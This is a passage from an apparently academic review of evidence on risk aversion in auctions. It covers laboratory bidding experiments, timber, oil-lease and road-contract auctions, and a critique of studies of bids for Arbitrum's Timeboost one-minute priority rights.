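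A model with risk-neutral bidders who differ from one another, perhaps because some enjoy winning, worked about as well. Bajari and Hortaçsu preferred that model in a 2003 version of their paper, but the published version, Bajari and Hortaçsu (2005), concludes that the risk-aversion model gives reasonable estimates. Even with the true values available, these data did not clearly favour one explanation.

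### Bidding for gambles

In all these auctions, bidders knew what profit they would make if they won. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Precautionary Bidding*, made the prize risky to test whether people cut their bids by more than the risk premium, as theory predicts for DARA bidders.

Seventy-five students in Munich first stated the lowest price at which they would sell each of 11 gambles, under a procedure that gave them no reason to misstate it. For an even chance of €12.76 or €4.76, the average price was €7.82. The gamble pays €8.76 on average, so the risk premium was €0.94. Later, the students bid in first-price auctions in groups of three. Each student bid for two of the gambles she had priced and, in separate auctions, for two certain prizes worth the prices she had stated for those gambles. The students were not told about this match. A bidder who subtracted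 only the risk premium would bid the same for a gamble as for the matching certain prize.

In 109 of the 150 matched pairs, the student bid less for the gamble, and in 35 she bid more. The estimated bid was about 85 cents per euro of value for certain prizes and 67 cents for gambles. These estimates imply average bids of about €5.33 for the gamble above, €6.71 for its certainty equivalent and €7.51 for a certain prize worth €8.76. The risk lowered the bid by about €2.18, of which the risk premium accounts for only €0.80. The other €1.38 is a quarter of the bid for the gamble, about twice the largest effect in Eső and White's calculations for CRRA bidders.

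Students also bid below the risk-neutral equilibrium for gambles and above it for prizes whose value is certain. Theory predicts this pattern when the risk in the prize is large compared with the risk of losing the auction.

Kocher and colleagues considered two other explanations. People often ask too much when they sell something, so the stated prices might have been higher than the gambles were worth to them. The auctions also described each gamble as a value plus or minus some amount, which might make people think about losses. In a second experiment, 75 new students chose between each gamble and a list of certain amounts instead of stating a selling price. They then cut their bids for gambles by 28 cents per euro of value, compared with 18 cents in the first experiment. Students who were more averse to losses in a separate test cut their bids by about 8 cents more than the others, but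 the others still cut theirs by 24 cents. The published version, *An experimental study of precautionary bidding* (Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, 2015), also reports strong evidence that is robust to changes in the design.

These checks don't rule out that people value the same gamble differently when they compete for it, because both experiments measured before the auctions what the gambles were worth to people.

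### The winner's curse in the laboratory

Kagel and Dan Levin ran experiments on common-value auctions in 1986. A computer drew a hidden value for the prize and gave each participant a signal within a known distance of it. Experienced participants in groups of three or four made profits, though smaller ones than in the risk-neutral equilibrium. In groups of six or seven they bid more and lost money on average. Risk aversion cannot explain such losses if bidders understand the auction, since a risk-averse person would rather not bid.

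One objection was that participants who had lost their starting money could gamble with nothing more to lose. Lind and Plott (1991), in *The Winner's Curse*, repeated and extended the experiments in a way that dealt with this problem, and participants still overbid and lost money. Hu and Zou (2008), in *Auctions under Payoff Uncertainty*, describe the role of risk aversion in these results as highly contentious, partly because for a long time there was little theory of how risk-averse bidders should bid for prizes with a common value.

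Ngangoué and Schotter (2022), in *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle*, show that overbidding depends on what bidders are uncertain about. In their first experiment, 107 students bid in groups of four for prizes that paid either a sum of money or nothing. In the common-value version, students knew the chance of being paid but not the sum. In the common-probability version, they knew the sum but not the chance. For example, one prize had a 60% chance of paying an unknown sum between 30 and 90 credits, and the matching prize had an unknown chance, between 30% and 90%, of paying 60 credits. If a student received a signal of 50 (credits or per cent) that was within 8 of the true figure, either prize was worth 30 credits on average before allowing for the winner's curse, and the risk-neutral equilibrium bid was 25.3.

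Students in the common-value auctions typically bid 13.6 credits more than the average payoff suggested by their signal. In the common-probability auctions they bid about 4 credits less, close to the risk-neutral equilibrium. Winners lost an average of 24 credits (about $4.00) in the common-value auctions and 10 credits (about $1.70) in the common-probability auctions.

The riskiness of the prizes does not explain this gap, which appeared in all eight versions of the experiment. In two of them, the common-value prize was usually the riskier one. A typical pair was a 40% chance of 60 credits for the common-value prize and a 60% chance of 40 credits for the other. Both are worth 24 credits on average, but the variance is 864 for the first and 384 for the second. Students bid more for the common-value prize, so in these versions they paid more for the riskier prize.

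When another 104 students priced the same prizes without rivals, they valued the common-value prizes at 2.4 credits above their average payoff and the common-probability prizes at 1.8 credits below, so on average they had almost no risk premium. Further experiments showed that people overestimated uncertain sums of money only in auctions, and that helping them with the estimates reduced the overbidding. An economist who saw only the bids might have concluded that the common-value bidders loved risk and the common-probability bidders did not.

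Overbidding from the winner's curse can also hide a risk discount. Suppose two bidders with CARA utility and ρ = 2 compete for a prize worth x₁ + x₂ + noise, and neither considers what winning implies about the other's signal. Without noise, a bidder with a signal of 0.5 would bid 0.69. Noise with a variance of 0.19 lowers her bid to 0.50, the same bid a risk-neutral bidder would make if she allowed correctly for the winner's curse. A normal-looking or high bid therefore does not prove that a bidder is indifferent to risk. A low bid does not prove that she is risk-averse either, because she may have learned to allow for the winner's curse or may expect little competition.

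### From students to firms

The degree of risk aversion estimated in these experiments cannot be applied to firms. With c = 0.5 and utility that depends only on the profit from one auction, an even chance of $10 or nothing is worth $2.50. If utility depends on total wealth, the same gamble is worth $4.999 to someone with $10,000 and the same c. Laboratory estimates describe people who consider each small prize separately, and they also vary across tasks. Mark Isaac and Duncan James found in 2000 that many people who looked risk-averse in first-price auctions looked risk-seeking when they stated selling prices for gambles.

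Kocher and colleagues expect precautionary bidding to matter more in real auctions, where the stakes are much higher. This is more plausible for a small building firm than for a trading firm that bids every minute. The trading firm is more like the participants in Magdeburg who were paid for 50 auctions at once.

Professional bidders are not always better than students at avoiding the winner's curse. Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin found in 1989 that construction executives suffered from it in the laboratory much as students did. Glenn Harrison and John List reported in 2008 that experienced sports-card dealers avoided it in their usual role but not in an unfamiliar one. Experience seems to help mainly in situations like those where people gained it, so firms that have bid for the same kind of prize for years probably overbid less than students do.

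## What do timber, oil and road-contract auctions show?

Firms that bid for timber, oil leases and building contracts have much more at stake than students in a laboratory, and they bid for a living. Some economists estimate how risk-averse these firms are from how they divide a bid among items whose quantities are uncertain. Others compare sealed bids with a separate measure of what the bidders thought the prize was worth. The estimates range from almost risk-neutral to so risk-averse that a firm could hardly stay in business.

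### Dividing a timber bid between species

The US Forest Service often uses "scale sales" to sell the right to cut timber in national forests in the north and west. The Service surveys a tract and publishes its estimate of the volume of each species. Firms usually survey the tract too, then bid a price per thousand board feet for each species. The firm with the highest total bid at the Service's estimated volumes wins, but it pays its bid prices on the volumes it actually cuts.

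Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, explain how this lets a firm gamble. Suppose the Service estimates that a tract is half Douglas fir and half hemlock, while a firm's own survey suggests 60% fir. A bid of $100 for each species and a bid of $50 for fir and $150 for hemlock both average $100 under the Service's estimate, but the firm expects to pay $100 with the even bid and $90 with the uneven one. If its survey is wrong and the tract is 60% hemlock, the uneven bid costs $110. If both species are worth $110 to the firm, the even bid guarantees a profit of $10, while the uneven bid earns $20 if the survey is right and nothing if the tract is 60% hemlock.

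Athey and Levin treat the uneven part of the bid as an investment in a risky asset whose return depends on the Service's estimation error. A risk-neutral firm would put as much of its bid as the rules allow on the species it thinks the Service has overestimated. A risk-averse firm would stop earlier, when the extra expected profit from skewing further no longer justifies the extra risk.

The data cover bids in 697 ascending auctions held in Oregon and Washington between 1976 and 1990, matched with records of the timber that the winners cut. The Forest Service's estimate of a species' share was wrong by more than five percentage points in 45% of the sales. Winners skewed their bids in the profitable direction in 58% of the sales, and more often when the Service's error was larger. The Service's minimum price for each species limited the skew in about 42% of cases. In the other cases, the winner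 bid more than the minimum on both species, which a risk-neutral firm with its own estimate would not do.

Athey and Levin conclude that the bids are consistent with risk aversion, and their figures allow a rough estimate of its size. Uneven prices saved the winner about $9,300 per sale on average. The typical skew was about $136 per thousand board feet, the average tract yielded about 3 million board feet, and the Service's error had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points. The gain from a typical skew therefore had a standard deviation of about $31,000. Under the mean-variance formula, a firm increases its skew until ρ equals the average gain divided by the variance of the gain, which makes ρ about 0.00001 per dollar. An even chance of $10,000 or nothing would be worth about $4,900 to such a firm, compared with $5,000 to a risk-neutral one. If the firm's survey had halved the standard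 deviation of its gain, ρ would be four times larger and the gamble would be worth about $4,500.

In both cases, the risk premium is half the average gain, or a little over 1% of the $374,000 that the average winner paid. The estimate of ρ is too high to the extent that minimum prices stopped firms from skewing as much as they wanted.

Firms might also have held back for other reasons, such as to avoid the closer watch that the Service sometimes kept on cutting after extreme skews. However, risk was the only reason firms gave Athey and Levin in interviews. In a separate survey that they cite, about half the bidders named risk as the main drawback of sales in which they pay a fixed sum for the whole tract.

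The losing bids are evidence against another possibility, that winners did not know the mix of species in advance but made their bids look well informed by destroying low-quality logs of the expensive species. The second-highest bidder skewed its bid in the right direction as often as the winner, although it did not cut the timber. The third- and fourth-highest bidders did so less often.

The species mix is a common-value element because it is the same whoever wins, and the firms' surveys produce different estimates of it. The firm whose estimate is furthest from the Service's expects to save the most through skewing, so it bids the highest and is the most likely to be wrong. Competition passes most of the expected saving on to the Service. A five-point error by the Service was associated with a winning bid $3.22 higher per thousand board feet, but only a $0.76 fall in its revenue, which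 was not statistically significant.

### Comparing sealed and ascending timber sales

The Forest Service also sells timber by sealed bid, so *Estimating risk aversion from ascending and sealed-bid auctions* (Lu and Perrigne, 2008) could estimate bidders' risk aversion by comparing the two formats, assuming private values. *Not Knowing the Competition* (Kong, 2019) cites their estimate of the CRRA parameter c as roughly 0.59. To a bidder with this c and utility over the profit from one auction, an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth about $1,840.

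Sandra Campo, Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong reached a similar conclusion in 2011, rejecting risk neutrality using only sealed timber bids. They assumed a formula for utility, and they assumed that one point in the distribution of private values, such as its upper end, depends in a known way on the tract's characteristics. To see why this is enough, suppose that the highest possible value is the same on two types of tract. The highest bid is 0.80 on one type and 0.90 on the other, and the risk-neutral formula implies profits of 0.40 and 0.20 at those bids. A CRRA bidder's profit is 1 − c times the risk-neutral figure, so the two highest values are equal only if c is 0.5, which makes both values 1. If the highest values actually differed, the estimate of c would be wrong.

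The comparison of formats in the timber data has two weaknesses. Forest managers choose the format partly based on the tract and the competition they expect, and the formats attract different bidders. Athey, Levin and Seira (2008), in *Comparing Open and Sealed Bid Auctions*, find that sealed-bid sales attract more small firms, which win more often there, and that these sales can also raise more revenue. Their private-value model, in which firms decide whether to take part, explains the differences without risk aversion. A researcher who attributed all of the extra sealed-bid revenue to risk aversion would therefore overestimate c.

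Another problem is that tracts differ in ways the researcher cannot see. *Identification and Estimation of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions* uses simulated auctions to measure the size of this problem. The next table shows the average estimate of c from a method that ignores these differences and relies on how bids change with the number of bidders.

| Do better tracts attract more bidders? | Estimate when c is really 0 | Estimate when c is really 0.3 |
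|---|---|---|
| No | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Slightly | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Strongly | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Hidden differences between tracts usually make bidders look risk-averse. But if better tracts attract many more bidders, bids rise steeply with competition, so the bias disappears or reverses.

The same paper corrects for hidden differences between auctions by using several bids from each one. For Forest Service timber sales, the corrected estimates show bidders close to risk-neutral, while the uncorrected method would reject risk neutrality.

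This result doesn't rule out mild risk aversion. With 900 simulated auctions, a test at the 10% significance level detected a c of 0.1 about 30% of the time and a c of 0.3 more than 90% of the time. For a bidder with a c of 0.1, an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth $4,630. The method could also underestimate c if bidders in auctions with more bidders had higher values for reasons other than the hidden quality of the tract. It also assumes private values. A common-value element is unlikely to explain why these bidders look risk-neutral, because it usually makes bidders look more cautious than they are.

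### Oil leases and unknown rivals

The New Mexico State Land Office sells drilling rights in the Permian Basin, an oil region that companies have drilled since the 1920s. It uses both first-price sealed-bid auctions and English auctions. Kong compares 674 leases sold by sealed bid with 556 sold by English auction, all for 320 acres and sold between 2005 and 2014. Average revenue was $128,822 in the sealed-bid sales and $102,481 in the English ones. After allowing for differences between the leases, Kong finds that sealed bidding earned about 30% more.

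The leases in the two groups might have differed in quality, so Kong controls for the oil and gas that each tract later produced. Kong also predicts each lease's price from sealed bids for nearby leases, since geology changes gradually from place to place. These controls hardly change the gap between the formats. The two groups of leases are also well mixed geographically.

Firms bidding for these leases do not know how many rivals they have. About 16% of the sealed-bid auctions received only one bid, and those bids averaged seven times the reserve price of roughly $5,000. A firm that knew it was alone would have bid the reserve. In the English auctions, a lone bidder can see that nobody else is bidding, and 12% of those leases sold at exactly the reserve.

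Uncertainty about the number of rivals does not by itself change average revenue, but it does when bidders are risk-averse. Suppose a bidder values the prize at 1 and has one possible rival, who turns up half the time with a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The next table shows what the bidder pays on average in a first-price auction.

| | Knows whether the rival is there | Doesn't know |
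|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Square-root utility (c = 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.42 |

A risk-neutral bidder bids 0.50 if she knows the rival is there and nothing if she knows the rival is absent. If she doesn't know, she bids 0.25. A risk-averse bidder pays more on average in both cases to reduce her risk of losing, and she pays the most when she doesn't know whether the rival is there.

Kong estimates risk aversion by Lu and Perrigne's method, dividing the bidders into three groups and assuming that each group has the same values and utility function in both formats. The estimated c is 0.31 for the most frequent bidder, a local company with about 300 employees, 0.77 for the 32 other firms that won most often, and 0.60 for the 83 occasional bidders. Kong can reject risk neutrality only for the group of 32 firms. Counting potential rivals differently gives estimates of 0.24, 0.78 and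 0.39, in the same order.

Kong then simulates the revenue from a typical lease, removing possible causes of the gap one after another.

| Simulation | English | Sealed bid |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | $87,736 | $118,718 |
| Firms equally likely to take part in either format | $81,473 | $118,718 |
| As above, but bidders are risk-neutral and know their rivals | $81,473 | $80,848 |

Different participation rates explain none of the gap, because firms were on average more likely to take part in the English auctions. Differences between the three groups of bidders explain almost none of it, since the gap disappears in the last row even though those differences remain. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from risk aversion combined with firms not knowing their rivals. The last step removes both at once, so it does not show how much of the gap would remain if risk-averse firms knew their rivals.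 In the two-bidder example, half of the extra payment would remain.

Firms might enter only when they value a lease highly, so that those taking part in sealed-bid sales have higher values on average. Kong repeats the analysis with the strongest version of this assumption for the two groups that take part more often in English auctions. The gap shrinks slightly, but risk aversion and unknown rivals still explain most of it. The same is true in two simulations where only the middle group is appreciably risk-averse.

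Collusion in the English auctions could also produce the gap. In its simplest form, all but one of the colluding firms would stay silent. English sales at the reserve should then outnumber sealed-bid sales with a single bid, but there were fewer. This comparison would not detect a group whose members bid a little above the reserve and then stopped.

Kong's assumption of private values is more plausible in New Mexico than in most oil auctions. Records from earlier wells are public, the geology is well known, and firms value leases differently because their drilling plans and costs differ. Kong accepts that some common-value element probably remains. If bidders were risk-neutral, correlated information would make the English auction earn more, so correlated information cannot explain why sealed bidding earned more in New Mexico.

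### Contracts with unknown costs

A builder usually has to bid before knowing what a job will cost. Luo, Perrigne and Vuong (2018), in *Auctions with ex post uncertainty*, propose a way to estimate the effect of this risk when the lowest price wins. In their model, each bidder knows her own private cost, but a random shock changes it after the auction. The shock can be the same for everyone or specific to each bidder. Risk-averse bidders raise their prices by at least the risk premium, as in Eső and White's theory, and some may need such a large premium that they stay out.

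Variation in the number of bidders is not enough to reveal the distribution of the shock, so the estimates use assumed formulas for both the utility function and the shock. The results depend heavily on these formulas, but data on the risk itself would reduce this dependence.

Road and bridge contracts provide such data. Bolotnyy and Vasserman note that Massachusetts and 40 other states pay contractors by the unit of work. The rules match those of a scale sale, except that the lowest total wins. The state records both the estimated and the actual quantities.

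Suppose a repair job needs excavation and concrete, each costing the contractor $100 per unit. The state estimates 100 units of each. The contractor agrees about the concrete but expects 110 units of excavation, with a standard deviation of 20. She has CARA utility with ρ = 0.001 per dollar. The next table shows four ways to bid a total of $20,000. The last is a lump-sum contract, under which the state pays $20,000 whatever quantities are used.

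| Bid | Average profit | Standard deviation | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for each | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $125 for excavation, $75 for concrete | $250 | $500 | $125 |
| $200 for excavation, nothing for concrete | $1,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| Lump sum of $20,000 | −$1,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 |

Bidding each item at cost insures the contractor completely, because the state's payment for any extra excavation equals its cost. Charging more for excavation is a bet that the state has underestimated the quantity. A risk-neutral contractor would choose the third bid, but the second is this contractor's best way to reach $20,000. Her best markup on excavation is the expected overrun divided by ρ times the variance, or 10/(0.001 × 400) = $25. If the standard deviation were 40 instead of 20, it would be only $6.25. An economist who knows how often and by how much quantities differ from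 the estimates can therefore estimate ρ from how markups fall as uncertainty rises.

Bolotnyy and Vasserman study bids for bridge maintenance contracts in Massachusetts. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The case for scaling auctions when spending on infrastructure*, contractors bid high on items whose quantities tend to exceed the state's estimates and low on items whose quantities tend to fall short. They also bid less for items with more uncertain quantities. Bolotnyy and Vasserman use these bids to estimate the contractors' risk aversion and private costs, and simulate other kinds of auction. They conclude that paying by the unit costs substantially less than using lump-sum contracts.

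In the example, unit pricing saves money by shifting some of the risk from the contractor to the state. Under a lump-sum contract, she bears the full cost of any extra excavation. If competition left her no better off winning than losing, she would bid $23,000, which is the average cost of $21,000 plus a risk premium of $2,000. Under unit pricing, her bid would total $19,875 and the state would pay $21,125 on average, so the lump-sum contract would cost the state about 9% more. With a risk-neutral contractor, both contracts would cost $21,000 on average. A state pays for many projects at once, so it can bear the risk of one overrun more easily than a small family firm can.

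The low prices for uncertain items could have causes other than risk aversion. Some construction contracts let either side renegotiate a unit price if the quantity differs too much from the estimate. Even a risk-neutral contractor would then gain less from charging a high price for an item with an uncertain quantity, because that price is more likely to be renegotiated. Government buyers may also reject bids with very uneven prices, but this would lead contractors to limit all large markups, not mainly those on uncertain items.

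Another advantage of lump-sum contracts is that the contractor bears the cost of extra concrete and so has a reason to use less of it. Under unit pricing, a contractor who is paid more than cost for each unit has a reason to use more. A simulation that kept quantities fixed would therefore overstate the savings from unit pricing. Contractors have less room to cut quantities when engineers decide what a bridge needs.

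### The estimates on one scale

The next table shows how much an even chance of $10,000 or nothing would be worth to bidders with the estimated levels of risk aversion. A risk-neutral bidder would value it at $5,000. The table includes the Russian government purchases of printing paper that Aryal and colleagues studied. The species row uses the rough calculation from Athey and Levin's figures.

| Market and study | Assumption about value | Estimate | Worth of the gamble |
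|---|---|---|---|
| Timber, bids divided between species (Athey and Levin) | Common | ρ ≈ 0.00001 per dollar | $4,900 |
| Timber, two formats (Lu and Perrigne) | Private | c = 0.59 | $1,840 |
| Oil leases, most frequent bidder (Kong) | Private | c = 0.31 | $3,660 |
| Oil leases, other frequent winners (Kong) | Private | c = 0.77 | $490 |
| Oil leases, occasional bidders (Kong) | Private | c = 0.60 | $1,770 |
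| Printing paper, most frequent bidder (Aryal and colleagues) | Private | c = 0.2 | $4,200 |
| Printing paper, one-time bidders (Aryal and colleagues) | Private | c = 0.9 | $10 |

A CRRA bidder whose utility depends only on the profit from one auction values an even chance of any sum at the same fraction of that sum. For a CARA bidder, the fraction falls as the sum grows. With a ρ of 0.00001, an even chance of $100,000 is worth $38,000, or 38% of the sum instead of 49%. Timber firms might therefore look more cautious in a bet on a whole tract than in a bet on its mix of species.

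Few oil companies would sell a 50% chance of winning $10,000 for $490, even though most of the frequent winners in New Mexico are small. As with the laboratory estimates, the price would be close to $5,000 if utility depended on the firm's total wealth. High estimates of c based on a single auction's profit are better read as measuring how close sealed bids are to the estimated values, whatever the reason.

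The private-value estimates also do not measure the discount for a risky prize. Suppose that uncertainty about oil prices reduces what every CARA bidder would pay for a lease by $20,000. Sealed bids and English-auction prices would both fall by that amount, so the gap between the formats would stay the same. Kong's method would estimate the same degree of risk aversion and values $20,000 lower, but it would not identify any of the reduction as a risk premium. Timber and road contracts can reveal such a premium because one firm prices several items with different risks in the same bid.

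## Do bids for one-minute priority rights contain a risk discount?

Timeboost, Arbitrum's auction of one-minute priority rights, ran from April 2025 to September 2026. Arbitrum executed transactions in the order they arrived, but when somebody had bought the minute, it delayed everyone else's by 200 milliseconds. Bidding opened 60 seconds before the minute began and closed 15 seconds before. The auction was second-price, so a lone bidder paid the reserve price of 0.001 ether (about $2 to $5 at the time). If nobody bid, no transactions were delayed.

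Arbitrum published the bids, and the winners' trades are public on the blockchain, so economists can look for a risk discount in hundreds of thousands of similar auctions. The main drawback is that there were few bidders. Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, found that Wintermute, Selini Capital and Kairos won 99.74% of 494,608 auctions up to April 2026. The first two are trading firms, while Kairos resold its priority to other traders. The median auction received two bids.

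### A prize that depends on volatility

Most buyers used the head start for arbitrage between Arbitrum's automated exchanges and large conventional ones. The profit from this trade grows with the square of the price change. If the earlier pool of 10,000 ether and $30 million in a dollar-linked token charged no trading fee, a trader could make about $750 from a 1% rise in ether's price on Binance by buying from the pool until the prices matched. A 2% rise would bring her about $2,970, because she could buy roughly twice as much ether and make roughly twice as much on each unit.

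For a small proportional change e, the profit is about $30 million × e²/4. The total profit over a minute is therefore $7.5 million times the sum of the squared changes, which on average equals the variance of the price over the minute. If ether's volatility is 70% a year, the one-minute variance is 0.49/525,600, so the pool yields about $7. At 140%, it yields about $28. Trading fees wipe out the profit on the smallest changes, but Ko and Park cite theoretical work in which the profit remains proportional to the variance. A Timeboost bidder needed to know only how much prices would move, not whether they would rise or fall.

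### Ko and Park's regression

Ko and Park ask whether bidders subtracted something because volatility is hard to forecast. In their model, a bidder's profit from a minute is α + β√P times the minute's variance. P is the price of ether, β is the profit she can extract from each unit of variance, and α covers everything that does not depend on volatility. By the mean-variance formula, the minute is worth

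α + β√P · m − (ρ/2)β²P · v

to her, where m is her forecast of the minute's variance and v is her uncertainty about that forecast (strictly, the variance of the variance). Ko and Park assume private values, so under the second-price rule she bids exactly this amount. A risk-averse bidder should bid more when m is higher and less when v is higher. A risk-neutral bidder has a ρ of zero and ignores v.

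The data cover 264,959 minutes, all but one of those from May to October 2025, and the two bidders who won over 90% of them. Since the bidders' forecasts are private, Ko and Park replace m with the realized sum of squared one-second changes in ether's price during the minute for sale, and v with an estimate based on how unevenly those squared changes were spread over the 60 seconds. They also allow for minutes in which a bidder may have stayed out because the prize was worth less to her than the reserve.

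| | Bidder 0x8c6f | Bidder 0x95c0 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on expected variance | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Coefficient on uncertainty | −2.08 | −3.19 |
| The same, using the previous minute's prices | −0.93 | −1.80 |
| The same, month by month | −0.08 to −2.71 | −2.17 to −3.64 |
| The same, more volatile half of minutes | −1.6 | −2.3 |
| The same, less volatile half of minutes | −87 | −145 |

The coefficient on uncertainty is negative and statistically significant for both bidders in every version. Ko and Park conclude that the bids contain a risk discount. They suggest that Timeboost captured a smaller share of arbitrage profits when markets were turbulent, because volatility was harder to predict at those times.

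### Other sources of the negative sign

Uncertainty about a variance tends to grow with the square of the variance, and Ko and Park note that their two measures roughly follow this pattern. Any bid that rises less than proportionally with the variance can therefore produce a negative coefficient on uncertainty. For example, if a bidder bids √x for a minute with variance x and uncertainty x², she bids 1, 2 and 3 for variances of 1, 4 and 9. The formula 0.6 + 0.417x − 0.017x² fits these bids up to rounding. The last term would look like a risk discount, although the bidder never considered uncertainty.

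The actual bids look much like this. When Ko and Park also run the regression in logarithms and leave out uncertainty, a doubling of the variance raises the two firms' bids by only 37% and 41%. There are several possible reasons besides risk aversion. A firm with limited capital cannot exploit every opportunity in a volatile minute. According to Messias and Ferreira Torres, the dominant bidders also cap their bids. And nobody expected the movement in many of the most volatile minutes, so even a risk-neutral firm with the best possible forecasts would have bid too little for them.

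The difference between quiet and volatile minutes also points to a curved bidding rule. If ρ and β were constant, as the mean-variance model with stable bidders implies, the coefficient on uncertainty would be about the same in both halves of the data. Instead it is 54 times larger in the quiet half for one bidder and 63 times larger for the other. A rule like √x is steepest at low values, so it would produce a larger coefficient in the quiet half. Ko and Park, however, suspect a numerical problem caused by the tiny figures.

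In the logarithmic version, bids fall as uncertainty rises even when the total variance is the same, so a curve is not the whole explanation. The fall may come from how the regression measures uncertainty. Suppose the squared price changes in a minute add up to 60. If each second contributes 1, the measure is zero. If a single second contributes all 60, it is about 3,200. A sudden jump often follows news that nobody foresaw, and the market may have looked quiet until then. In that case, even risk-neutral firms would have bid less for the minute with the jump, because they expected smaller price changes.

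Ko and Park try to address this problem by using the previous minute's prices instead. The regression then fits the bids better, and the coefficients on uncertainty shrink by about half. But bidding closed 15 seconds before that minute ended, so bidders could not see the last quarter of it. Jumps also remain a problem, because a risk-neutral forecaster should give them less weight than steady movement. Tim Bollerslev, Andrew Patton and Rogier Quaedvlieg showed in 2016, with stock-market data, that volatility forecasts improve when they give less weight to past readings that are likely to be noisy.

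Errors in Ko and Park's measures can bias the coefficient on uncertainty in either direction. Ko and Park argue that these errors push both coefficients towards zero, which would make the discount they find stronger evidence. That would be true if the regression had one imperfect measure, but it has two that are correlated, so an error in the measure of expected variance also distorts the coefficient on uncertainty.

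The published tables also contain an error that makes the handling of missing bids hard to check. Ko and Park warn that the reserve price hides a large share of bids. The table for the main regression lists all 264,959 observations as hidden, which would leave no bids to analyse. The table for the logarithmic version gives 9,151,360 hidden observations, which is more than 34 times the number of minutes. For comparison, Wintermute and Selini both bid in about 90% of auctions in early February 2026, and their median bids were six to eight times the reserve.

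### How risk-averse would the firms have to be?

The two coefficients together imply a value for ρ, which Ko and Park do not report. The coefficient on expected variance estimates β and the coefficient on uncertainty estimates (ρ/2)β², so ρ is twice the second divided by the square of the first. In the units of the regression, this gives

2 × 2.08 / 0.347² ≈ 34 for one bidder and 2 × 3.19 / 0.442² ≈ 33 for the other,

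per thousand dollars, or about 0.03 per dollar. The two firms' figures are strikingly similar, but they are far too high. A bidder with CARA utility and a ρ of 0.034 would value an even chance of $10,000 or nothing at about $20. The coefficients from the previous minute's prices imply a ρ of 0.010 to 0.013, and the gamble would then be worth between $54 and $69. By comparison, a firm with $1 million of capital and logarithmic utility has a ρ of 0.000001 and would value it at $4,988.

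Measurement error could have made the estimate of β too small, and so the estimate of ρ too large. But even if the true β were three times the estimate, ρ would fall only to a ninth of its estimated value, and the gamble would still be worth less than $200. No firm that traded millions of dollars a day would turn down the gamble at that price. Either the traders who set the bids were averse to the risk in single minutes in a way that made no sense for their firms, or most of the estimated discount comes from something other than risk aversion.

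The discount is small in a typical minute. With ether at $3,500 and a steady volatility of 70% a year, the regression predicts that the first bidder will bid about 0.0065 ether, or $23. The uncertainty term lowers that bid by only about 1%, but the reduction would be 25% if all the price movement came in a single second. Most of the evidence for a discount therefore comes from minutes with sudden jumps, which bidders were least able to foresee.

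### Do buyers of variance usually pay less than it is worth?

Ko and Park support their hypothesis by analogy to variance swaps, whose buyers pay a fixed rate and receive an amount that depends on how much the price actually varied. They define the variance risk premium, the gap between the rate and the average outcome, as the variance implied by option prices minus the variance that followed, and write that it is negative on average. That would mean buyers paid less than they received on average, as Timeboost bidders would if they were risk-averse.

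The evidence from stock markets has the opposite sign. In a 2009 study that Ko and Park cite, Peter Carr and Liuren Wu subtracted the variance swap rate from the variance that followed. The difference was strongly negative for the main US stock indexes, meaning that buyers paid more than they got back on average. Egloff, Leippold and Wu also estimate that an investor in the S&P 500 should sell short-term variance swaps, which makes sense only if buyers overpay.

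If Timeboost resembled this market, where buyers pay extra for protection against crashes, bids would be above the expected profit. It might, since the main bidders are also market makers on other exchanges. Market makers tend to lose money when prices move suddenly and faster traders trade against their outdated quotes. A head start that earns most in those minutes would offset some of the losses, so a risk-averse firm might bid more for it. The analogy therefore does not support a risk discount, although firms without market-making positions could still apply one.

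### Did the firms bid less than they earned?

A more direct test is to compare the bids with the profits. *TimeBoost* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, including Ko and Park, 2025) estimates the two firms' profits by valuing each fast-lane trade at the Binance price five seconds later. The next table gives the totals, in thousands of dollars, for the minutes each firm won.

| | Winning bids | Price paid | Profit on all trades | Profit on profitable trades only |
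|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute, August 2025 | 656 | 342 | 578 | 1,275 |
| Selini, August 2025 | 376 | 237 | 496 | 865 |
| Wintermute, June to August | 1,848 | 1,138 | 863 | 2,152 |
| Selini, June to August | 1,718 | 1,087 | 1,074 | 2,070 |

Counting only profitable trades, winning bids from June to August were 14% below Wintermute's profit and 17% below Selini's. Counting all trades, the bids were 114% above Wintermute's profit and 60% above Selini's, and both firms paid more for their minutes of priority than they earned in them. The researchers prefer to leave out losing trades because market makers sometimes trade to rebalance their holdings rather than to profit from the trade itself. But some losing trades must be arbitrage that went wrong, and leaving those out overstates the profit.

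Even with perfect figures, the gap between bids and profits would not measure a risk discount, because a firm that lost the auction could still trade in the ordinary lane. In the first twelve days of February 2026, Selini earned more there than in the fast lane, according to the resale study by Mamageishvili and colleagues. If a firm expects to make $60 in a minute with the head start and $25 without it, the head start is worth $35. A risk-neutral firm would bid $35, and an economist who compared that bid with the $60 would mistake the difference for a 42% risk discount.

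A winning bid above the expected profit would not prove that a firm liked risk either. As in the two-bidder example, a bid in a second-price auction can exceed any sensible forecast of the profit, because the winner usually pays much less than it bid. Messias and Ferreira Torres find that winning bids averaged 2.46 times the price paid.

### Forecasting and the winner's curse

Timeboost bidders were poor at predicting profits in single minutes. In the 2025 study by Mamageishvili and colleagues, the variance of the price during a minute explained 33% of the variation in profits from trading ether against a dollar-linked token, while the price paid for the minute explained 3%. The price paid for the following minute explained 7%, though it could not have affected profits already made, probably because bidders based their bids on recent results. The correlation between bids and profits was 0.50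 for the minute before the one for sale, 0.27 for the minute itself and 0.22 for the minute after.

Bids predicted profit much better over longer periods. For windows between August 2025 and mid-February 2026, Mamageishvili and colleagues compare the average winning bid with the total profit in the same window. The table gives the ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the rank correlation, which measures only whether higher bids go with higher profits.

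| Window | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 15 minutes | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| 30 minutes | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 1 hour | 0.40 | 0.80 |

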